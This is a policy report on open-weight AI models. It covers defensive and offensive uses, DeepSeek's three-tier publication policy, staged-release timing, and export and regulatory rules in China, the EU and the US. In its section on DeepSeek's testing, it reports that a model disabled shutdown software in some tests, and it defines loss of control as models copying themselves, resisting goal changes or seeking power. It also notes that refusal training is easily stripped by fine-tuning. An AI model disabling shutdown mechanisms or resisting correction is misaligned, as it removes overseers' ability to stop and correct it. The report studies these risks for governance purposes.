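The mistake is hard to avoid because attackers and investigators both ask how a piece of malicious code works, and their requests may be identical. Kapoor and colleagues had noted in 2024 that a closed developer would struggle to tell legitimate searches for software flaws from malicious ones. A stricter filter stops more attackers but also more investigators. An open-weight model lets investigators decide which requests to allow, but it lets attackers do the same.

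The benefit of openness, like the risk, depends on what people could have done without open models. Hugging Face's engineers could have analysed the attack by hand, more slowly, or asked for the special access that Anthropic and OpenAI give some organisations for defensive work. Such access works well if an organisation arranges it in advance but is less useful on the day of a breach. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time the open models saved. Hugging Face also had unusually skilled staff and strong reasons to use open models, so a hospital facing the same attack might have gained much less.

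Open weights also support outside research more broadly. Many studies of how models work internally need access to the weights, as do the experiments on undoing safeguards described earlier. Some social scientists who study toxic speech need models without safety filters. Researchers can also repeat experiments on a downloaded copy because it stays the same, but they can't do so on the old models that closed developers regularly retire.

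Some research requires the training data as well as the weights, such as checking whether a model learned a prejudice from that data or whether the data included a test's answers. Most open-weight developers keep their training data secret. Even when researchers have the access they need, someone still has to pay for the hardware and do the work.

More than 70 companies argued in a July 2026 letter that open weights help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make them harder to develop. Both may be right in part, because researchers have learned a great deal about safeguards from open models, but those safeguards are easier to enforce on closed ones.

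### Whether open weights disperse power

There are two main reasons to think that open weights disperse power. Anyone can change an open-weight model, so more people can decide what it may do, while a closed developer makes that decision for all its customers. Companies can also build products on open-weight models without paying for pretraining, which should increase competition among those products.

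Open weights also let customers move to a different host without changing models, or run the model on their own hardware. If a closed developer raises its prices, changes its rules or retires a model, customers have to accept this or rebuild their product around another model. Even open-weight customers who never move benefit, because a host that charges too much can lose them.

Prices only partly support this argument. V4 Pro is very cheap, but GLM-5.2, which is also open, cost more than half as much as Opus in AISI's tests. DeepSeek has set low prices since V2, so its own strategy may explain V4 Pro's price better than competition between hosts. Licences can also weaken that competition. Moonshot's conditions for large hosts, for example, may leave its customers with fewer alternative suppliers.

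The way out is also limited to models that someone has already published. A company that built its product on Qwen3.8-Max can keep using those weights, but it can't download Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba withheld it. Its old model falls further behind each year. Fine-tuning can keep that model useful for a narrow task, but few companies have the money and chips to train a new base model.

Open weights therefore limit what a developer can take back, but they give users no say over what it publishes next. Kapoor and colleagues thought open models were unlikely to reduce concentration in computing and specialised hardware. Nvidia, the leading chip maker, has since bought Hugging Face, the main platform for distributing these models.

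Publishing a model's weights also gives power to people who intend harm. Ding and Anderson report that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and change their settings. The same features appeal to a hospital with confidential records, and a developer can't offer them to the hospital without also offering them to hackers.

### The case for each side

Supporters of open weights can argue that serious attackers will get capable AI anyway, by opening false accounts, disguising their requests or using a closed model from a careless developer. Honest defenders follow the rules, so filters that wrongly block requests hurt them more than attackers. With open weights, a small country's government or a local hospital can protect itself without permission from a company in San Francisco or Beijing, and no developer can switch off their tools during a crisis. Open weights also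 let independent researchers check developers' claims and prevent a small group of companies from deciding what everyone's AI may do.

Opponents can reply that a developer can't reverse the publication of weights, whereas one that keeps a model closed can later relax a filter, approve more defenders or publish the weights. Closed developers could provide much of the defensive benefit by approving trustworthy organisations quickly. A record of past attacks is also a poor guide to rare disasters. If a future model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, a single misuse might outweigh years of benefits.

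The framework can't settle this dispute because it doesn't compare benefits with risks or include the drawbacks of keeping a model closed, and it covers only dangers people have already thought of. For biology, the disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give a small chance of enormous harm.

For cyberattacks, more depends on how quickly defenders act. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months, so defenders with access to closed models have that long to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. This head start is a good argument for delaying publication, but it helps only organisations that use it. The Greek government body that Vapor Panda attacked, for example, had probably not changed its mail-server keys in four years.

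## How developers decide whether to publish weights

Defenders' head start depends on whether and when developers publish their weights. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published its rules for that decision in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, the large-scale harm that very capable general-purpose models could cause.

DeepSeek had already tested its models for such dangers in private, according to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025), which noted that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce their findings. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments had announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which encouraged companies to name in advance the capabilities they considered too dangerous and to plan what they would do if a model reached them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) valued the flexibility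 of such voluntary commitments but did not consider them a replacement for regulation.

### What DeepSeek tests for

DeepSeek's policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model, for example because it copies itself, resists changes to its goals or seeks power.

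According to 新京报's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), DeepSeek asks, in order, what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for this kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It repeats these questions for each risk.

The second question makes sense when the risk is loss of control. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that can and tends to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Even a small tendency matters when many people use a model. The Straits Times reports that V4.1 Flash, which disabled shutdown software in some of Fangcun's tests, processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week after its October update. A model's tendencies offer much less protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can change them by fine-tuning.

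DeepSeek answers the third question separately for published weights and for its own website and paid service. Before it publishes a model, it must test the model with service-level safeguards switched off, since people who download the weights won't have them. This matters because R1 depended heavily on DeepSeek's filter to resist jailbreaks. But the model still has its refusal training when the filter is off. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss and deliberately trained a copy of the model to be dangerous before deciding to publish the original.

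### The three tiers

For each risk, DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest models anyone can download and the leading models available only through a developer's service. The model's overall ranking doesn't affect its tier.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
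| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, committee approval; consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | As a rule, no publication unless red-line analysis finds a sufficient, internally documented safety margin; committee approval |

DeepSeek's red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after mitigation with a limit the company won't cross. The gap is the safety margin. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Only IT之家 mentions that DeepSeek must consider staging L2 releases.

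Recent models show how the tiers would work. Within a day of its launch on 16 July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a front-end coding ranking, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). That wouldn't have put K3 in L3, because front-end coding isn't one of the four risks. K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, so it would probably have been L2. About a month later, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, and it would probably have been L2 as well.

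### How a rival's release changes the tier

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that scores 60 on a cyberattack test and 40 on a biology test. The table shows the new model's tiers before and after a rival publishes a model that scores 65 on the cyberattack test. All scores are invented.

| | New model | Strongest open model | Global frontier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
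| Cyberattacks, before the rival's release | 60 | 55 | 75 | L2 |
| Cyberattacks, after the rival's release | 60 | 65 | 75 | L1 |

Before the rival's release, DeepSeek would have to carry out a red-line analysis for cyberattacks and get the committee's approval. Afterwards, DeepSeek's model would need only the ordinary safety assessment, although its ability to attack computers had not changed. The rival wouldn't have to follow any such policy, so one careless developer could lower the requirements for every company that compares its models in this way.

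The change of tier is easy to defend on marginal-risk grounds. Once anyone can download a model that scores 65, one that scores 60 should add little to what attackers can do. If DeepSeek withheld the weaker model, attackers would use the rival's model and honest users would lose a useful one.

This defence wrongly assumes that attackers always want the most capable open model. GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek V4 Pro in AISI's cyber tests, so by July a model with V4 Pro's abilities would have been L1. Yet V4 Pro was far cheaper to run, and TeamT5 names low cost among hackers' reasons for preferring DeepSeek. The tiers measure only capability, but a weaker model can also add a lot of risk if it makes attacks much cheaper.

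The moving boundary also makes it easier for small increases in risk to add up unnoticed. Each slightly better model that passes an L2 review becomes the new reference, and competitors can then publish anything weaker as L1. A red line would eventually stop this, but only if DeepSeek kept it fixed and measured the total risk each time.

Even L3 may delay publication more often than it prevents it. If DeepSeek withheld a model because it matched the best closed model at hacking, another developer would probably publish an equally capable one within four to seven months, at the present lag. Closed developers would usually have moved ahead by then, so the withheld model would fall to L2, or to L1 if the newly published model was stronger. DeepSeek could then reconsider publishing it under easier conditions.

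The upper boundary could also stop moving. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. If closed developers slowed down while DeepSeek continued at the same speed, its models would reach L3 sooner and the policy would become stricter. But DeepSeek might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American work. (These figures compare countries, so they aren't estimates of the open-closed lag.)

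### What the policy leaves to DeepSeek

DeepSeek runs the tests, so it has considerable influence over the tier. Even careful testers get different results. GLM-5.2, for example, has two ExploitBench scores, 21.4 and 24 per cent. If it were the strongest open model, another model that scored 23 per cent would be L2 by the first result and L1 by the second.

The choice of tests can matter even more, as it did when DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of how far V4 Pro lagged behind the frontier differed by about six months. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to show that its models are close to the frontier, which should make it harder to place them in a low tier. But a company can advertise its coding results and still choose an easy hacking test for its safety assessment, or make little effort to get the model to perform at its best.

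A new AI technology ethics committee must approve any L2 or L3 model before DeepSeek publishes it. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek may invite outside experts when it considers this necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee's own members all work for DeepSeek, which Liang controls.

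For an L3 model, DeepSeek must keep an internal written record of the safety margin. Staff could use it later to find out who approved a release and why, but outsiders can't use it to check the decision. DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card describing each general-purpose model it releases, and a technical report in suitable cases, according to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). If the card gave the tier for each risk and the test scores behind it, other researchers could at least repeat the comparison.

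None of the press accounts mentions an outside body that could penalise DeepSeek for breaking its own rules. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. If DeepSeek published weights by mistake, it couldn't recall them.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which appeared in late November. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the fee in advance, so it couldn't depend on the outcome. This is much better than a company assessing itself. However, the model's name suggests that this version dates from 13 August. If so, the results came out more than three months later, too late for the public to judge the model before its launch. An assessment of this kind, published before the weights, would let outsiders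 check the tier while DeepSeek could still change its mind.

### How other developers decide

Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August, Z.ai took the more practical precaution of reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about vulnerabilities. A warning lets the people responsible for a program fix a particular flaw before anyone can download the model, whereas DeepSeek uses a tier only to decide how carefully to proceed. But Z.ai could warn organisations only about flaws it knew of, and people who downloaded the model could use it to search any program for others. The review also didn't stop Z.ai from releasing a model whose refusals Anthropic found easy to get around.

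Z.ai has been more cautious with GLM-5.4 and is withholding the weights until it finishes its security work. Because it sells access to the model in the meantime, outsiders can't easily tell a long safety review from a profitable delay. They could if Z.ai published a test that the model had to pass before release.

Moonshot aims not to extend the frontier of cyber capability with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is similar to DeepSeek's L3 but slightly weaker. Moonshot could publish a model that exactly matched the best closed model in cyber capability without breaking its aim, while DeepSeek would need to document a safety margin.

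Alibaba gave no safety reason for withholding Qwen4-Max's weights and didn't say what would lead it to publish them, so the decision can't be used to predict what it will do with its next model. If its motive was commercial, competition could just as easily lead it to publish its next flagship.

Western developers of open models haven't always been more transparent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, Meta had released its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit it to disclosing one. Mistral had only a framework for moderating users' inputs, which people who download the models can leave out, and no further tests of dangerous capabilities. Meta has since given Muse Spark Open extra safety training.

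### Requiring proof of safety

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a stricter form of tiered release, in which a developer would publish weights only with credible evidence that it can effectively mitigate the risks. Developers could still offer less open access to models that don't meet this standard. Safety institutes and other specialists would assess models and define thresholds, and governments would enforce the rules.

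The standard Özcan and colleagues propose differs from DeepSeek's policy mainly in how it treats models that are dangerous but not unusually so. DeepSeek's policy places a model in L1 if a stronger open model already exists. Under the proposed standard, a rival's publication of a dangerous model is not evidence that another dangerous model is safe, so the developer would still have to show that it had dealt with the risk.

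A requirement for proof avoids the moving boundary but has a serious weakness when only some developers accept it. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous. If each of 12 developers independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly publishing such a model, the chance that at least one did so would be about 72 per cent (1 − 0.9¹²). Developers watch one another and use similar tests, so their errors aren't independent, but the least cautious developer still has the greatest effect on what attackers can download. A company that follows the stricter rule alone gives up the benefits of publishing its model and may prevent little harm. This is the best argument for DeepSeek's relative tiers and for a common standard that would make them unnecessary.

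DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research, help the economy, improve transparency and strengthen society's defences. Özcan and colleagues agree that openness has large benefits and say they want to secure it. They disagree with DeepSeek mainly over the burden of proof. Their standard is hard to apply to cyberattacks, because nobody can show that a capable coding model won't help hackers, and a strict reading could rule out most useful models. It suits biological weapons better, since few users need the dangerous knowledge and a single mistake could be catastrophic. Because DeepSeek already classifies each risk separately, it could adopt a fixed limit for biology and keep comparing its models with others for hacking.

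### Whether a delay helps defenders

A staged release gives access in steps, for example by offering a model as a service or to a group of testers before publishing the weights. If closed models have had a capability for L months when an open-weight model acquires it, and the developer waits another d months before publishing, defenders' head start is

H = L + d

Özcan and colleagues report that Epoch AI estimated L in 2024 at roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. For cyberattacks, L is now about four to seven months. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and Z.ai waited about two weeks with GLM-5.3.

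How much such short delays help depends on how fast organisations repair their systems. Suppose they fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every h months. After t months, the share still vulnerable is

2^(−t/h)

With h = 3, about 40 per cent of machines are still vulnerable after four months and 35 per cent after four and a half, so the extra two weeks protect about one machine in 20. This assumes that defenders began looking for the flaw as soon as closed models could find it. If they learn of it only from the open developer's review, as may have happened with some of Z.ai's warnings, 89 per cent of machines are still vulnerable after two weeks and half after three months.

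A three-month delay may achieve little if only one developer waits, though. If Moonshot had held back K3's weights for that long, it would have published them in late October. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which was better at cyberattacks, in late August, so attackers would have gained a similar capability only about a month later than they did. A long delay protects defenders only until another developer publishes a comparable model, and in the second half of 2026 a new leading open-weight model appeared every month or two.

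Short delays still have some value. While the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can correct faults it discovers and send warnings like Z.ai's. The benefit depends on whether it uses the time to test the model and contact the right people, and two weeks of ordinary sales would achieve little. Delays also hinder defenders who prefer open models because closed ones sometimes block their work, so a staged release should ideally give these defenders the weights or unfiltered access first.

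Closed developers may be able to give defenders more time than open ones can by restricting access at first, as they did with Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American developers held back each new model for an extra six months. If learning from American models saves Chinese developers about six months, they would fall further behind by roughly that much, and the gap at public release would hardly change. Defenders with early access could then have 10 to 13 months before anyone could download a similar model, instead of four to seven. If Chinese developers depend less on American models, open weights could arrive sooner, perhaps before the closed model's public release, which would leave organisations without early access no head start.

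## What governments in China, the EU and the United States require

A delay by one developer achieves little if a rival publishes a similar model in the meantime. A law can bind every developer in a country, but developers elsewhere can still publish, and no government can recall weights that people in other countries have already downloaded. The effect of a rule therefore depends on whether it applies to training a model, publishing its weights, or hosting or using them.

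| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | Point at which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| China: registration of technology exports | Binding since 16 October 2026 | Transfer abroad, including publication |
| China: new export bans and licences for AI | Draft | Transfer abroad, including publication |
| China: rules for generative AI services | Binding | Hosting and use in China |
| EU: AI Act | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Training and release in the EU |
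| United States: chip export controls | Binding | Training and hosting abroad |
| United States: federal limits on publishing weights | None | – |
| California: SB 53 | Binding | Release of the largest models |

### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

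The ministries would ban the export of six AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). One ban covers AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software flaws would need only a licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). This distinction suits specialised tools better than general models such as GLM-5.3, which can both find flaws and build exploits. It is unclear which rule would apply to a similar model.

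For large models, the draft covers the weights, source code, architecture and some training methods. A developer would need a licence to export them if the model meets any one of these tests:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or some similar measure.

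The Straits Times says the last two tests apply to models trained on "important data", a legal category of information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. Both law firms treat training on such data as a separate reason for control. Their reading is more likely to be right, because they go through the draft item by item. It makes the rule much broader, since a large enough model would need a licence even if it were trained only on public web pages.

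No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The parameter test already matters more, because Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max all exceed its limit of 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro is below the limit. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

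The top-ten test is the hardest to predict. The draft names no ranking organisation, and ChinaTalk notes that rankings often disagree. Volume of use counts, so a popular model such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash might need a licence even though it is fairly small and cheap.

### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

Under the draft, publishing the weights of a restricted model for the first time appears to count as an export. In answers reproduced by IT之家, the Commerce Ministry lists open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that would qualify for automatic licences. Such exports could go ahead after registration, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

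The table shows how the draft would treat different ways of making a restricted model available abroad.

| Way of supplying the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app or paid service | Not a technology export |
| Small version that runs on a user's device | Not a technology export |
| Developer's own servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Export that needs a licence |
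| First publication of the weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Weights that are already public | Exempt |

Keeping its intellectual property doesn't exempt a developer from the licence. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the requirement depends on whether someone abroad gains the ability to use the technology.

According to Akin, the automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies, so a developer couldn't use it to publish a model covered by the ban on malicious-code tools. The exemption for public technology applies to every AI item, including banned ones. A developer that published a banned model would break the law, but other people could then export the model freely. That seems perverse, though a licensing office could do little about copies already abroad.

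According to ChinaTalk, the exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro during the consultation, but it waited about two weeks after it began selling access, as it had for a similar time with Kimi K3, so there is no sign that it hurried.

### What already binds Chinese developers

The ministries began collecting information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies, including transfers already under way. The duty covers sales of intellectual property, licences to foreign users and changes that put Chinese technology under foreign control.

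An ordinary registration names the recipient and the intended use, which a developer can't know when it offers weights to everyone. The form has a separate space for exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk suggests that space may be meant for open releases.

On 22 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration did not open a new market. But it shows that the authorities expect developers to register open releases and can process a registration within six days. State media had reason to choose examples that went smoothly, and a less favoured company might wait longer.

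The licences and bans were apparently still a proposal at the start of December. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Ding and Anderson called the rules a draft two days later. On 20 November Akin said the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register were both unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, also calls the changes proposed, but the firm seems to have written it before the consultation ended. Developers can't rely on automatic licences until the ministries adopt the final rules.

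### Xi's support for open source and the case for tiers

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In the same speech he called for security, controllability and better protection against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that observers who took the speech as a promise of continued open releases overlooked those calls. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates from a 2017 government plan, written before modern language models existed. In Webster's view, Beijing wants both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

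The Chinese government gains a lot from open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that foreign developers improve published models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power. Chinese chip makers can adapt their products to the models, and government departments, banks and the armed forces can run them offline on confidential data. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because hardly anyone can run them at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States already has better models. But anyone can rent access to the largest models from a cloud company, which weakens this argument.

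Chinese legal scholars have proposed regulating models according to how dangerous they are. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers of basic models should only have to file information about them. Frontier models would be subject to export controls and a security assessment, and developers would generally not publish technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

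Officials had also shown some interest before October. By early July, the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and by the end of that month the state broadcaster's account was explaining tiered control to the public.

The October draft has a similar structure, with most AI technology unrestricted, some licensed and some banned. But automatic licensing would control frontier models much less strictly than Chen proposed. A company could publish a model with 3 trillion parameters after filling in a form, whereas DeepSeek's policy would require a detailed risk analysis if the model were near the frontier in a dangerous area. The state could later tighten the licence without changing the list of technologies.

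Webster points out that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights by legal or other means, so the release of Kimi K3 suggests that officials found the risk acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already monitors online life closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. A crackdown after such an attack would prevent the next release, but the model used in the attack would remain in circulation. Ding and Anderson report that China's economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. Standards that apply during development could reduce the danger before a model is published.

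### What the EU requires of open models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that a developer puts on the European market, whether through a paid service or as a free download. Its duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. A developer must normally write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Non-European developers must also appoint a representative in the EU.

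Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and need not appoint a representative, because they already publish much of this information. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary. The summary requirement matters for companies such as DeepSeek, which say little about their data.

To qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, a model must have a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it, and its developer must publish the weights along with information about its architecture and use. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 exclude licences that set thresholds based on user numbers or require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. Moonshot, Mistral and Meta attach such conditions to their largest open models, so those models probably don't qualify. DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models and Thinking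 Machines' Inkling are more likely to qualify.

The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example because of its capabilities or number of users, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

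The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whatever its licence. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially relevant for open models because compliance may be harder to achieve after publication.

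A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Mistral signed it and Meta refused. The code covers the same four dangers as DeepSeek's December policy. DeepSeek may have written its policy with Europe in mind, although safety researchers also commonly use these categories.

### Which open models cross the European threshold

Since training takes about 6 × N × D operations, a model with N active parameters reaches the threshold after

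D = 10^25 / (6 × N)

tokens. The table applies this formula to six open-weight models. A dash means no figure is given.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 operations | Tokens used in pretraining | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | – | Very probably |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion | 18 trillion | – | Very probably |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | 32 trillion | – | Unclear |
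| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 33 trillion | Probably, but only just |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 28.5 trillion | Probably not |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 128 trillion | 32 trillion | No |

Kimi K3 would be below the threshold only if Moonshot trained it on less than half as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese models, about 2 × 10^25 operations, is also well above the threshold.

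V4 Pro is a closer case, because its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3 per cent below the threshold. The stages after pretraining added nearly 5 per cent to V3's GPU-hours, and the same addition would bring V4 Pro to just over 10^25. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models to improve V4 Pro. The estimate is too rough to settle a legal dispute, but DeepSeek could hardly assume that V4 Pro was exempt.

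A threshold based on computation is easy to check against a developer's records, but it is a poor measure of danger. GLM-5.2 did better than V4 Pro in the British cyber tests, yet its predecessor GLM-5 probably falls below the threshold. If GLM-5.2 took about as much training as GLM-5, V4 Pro's developer would have stricter duties than GLM-5.2's. The Commission could correct this by using its power to designate models, provided it acted before the developer published the weights.

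### What the Commission can do after publication

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Three per cent of Moonshot's $300 million in annual recurring revenue would be $9 million, so its maximum fine would probably be €15 million. A fine that large would hurt a start-up, but it could be difficult to collect from a company with few European assets.

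The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer of a closed model could stop serving European customers. Moonshot could remove Kimi K3 from its Hugging Face page, but copies would remain on other people's machines, and Europeans could still download the model from someone else.

The law also does little about people who alter a downloaded model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. For a model that took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 7 × 10^24, more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so people who do only that generally don't take on a developer's duties, though other laws still apply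 if they commit crimes.

A developer can try to avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU from its licence. If a company then builds the model into a product for European customers, the guidelines make that company responsible as the model's developer. This gives honest businesses a good reason not to use the model but has little effect on hackers.

The EU's best opportunity to act is therefore before release, when a developer must test the model and notify the Commission. But notification doesn't give the Commission a general power to approve or reject a model in advance. The Commission would also have to act quickly, since Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model.

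### American policy on open weights

No US federal law requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, but it is a policy statement and doesn't require anyone to publish them.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. A developer could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration withdrew the framework two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang found that nothing had replaced it by August 2026.

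The US Commerce Department has much more control over closed models than over open-weight ones, as it showed in June 2026. It told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government later lifted the restrictions, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

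No order could have had this effect on Kimi K3. The American directive treated using a model through a service as an export, while China's draft excludes such use and covers the transfer of weights. Each approach fits how that country's leading companies distribute their models.

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about them at release. Large companies must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law applies to both open and closed models, but Kimi K3 was trained with about a fifth of the threshold amount, so it doesn't cover today's leading Chinese open models. The law relies mostly on disclosure and doesn't require developers to keep weights private.

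### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026 some people in Washington were discussing bans on open-weight models from particular countries and labels showing a model's origin. More than 70 companies signed a letter that month opposing a ban, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that open weights could hinder work on safeguards.

A ban on Chinese models would mostly affect American companies that obey the law. It could stop American cloud companies from hosting Kimi K3 and businesses from building products on it. A hacking group in China could keep using the model, while defenders such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate July's attack, would lose a useful tool.

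Banning American developers from publishing weights would work better in one respect, because it could stop a dangerous model from becoming available at all. At present it would prevent little, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. It would be more useful if Meta or another American company were about to publish a model more dangerous than any already available. Amodei's concern is therefore a stronger argument for checking future models than for prohibiting existing ones.

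Labelling requires less of users. A hospital could learn that its software runs on a Chinese model and decide whether to accept that. But people can rename and modify weights, and a company that gets a derived model from a supplier might not know the model's origin.

### Export controls that still work after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing is an obvious candidate because chips are harder to copy than weights. The government can restrict the supply of chips for training new models and for running large ones, even if it can't control the weights themselves.

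Controls on training have the broadest effect because they can delay models that don't exist yet. The November rule on renting advanced chips abroad takes this approach, but hackers can run existing models while staying well below its threshold.

A government could also require hosting companies to identify customers and watch for attacks, which would restore some of the safeguards lost when a developer publishes the weights. This might stop a criminal who can't afford hardware, but a state-backed group could use its own servers or a host in another country.

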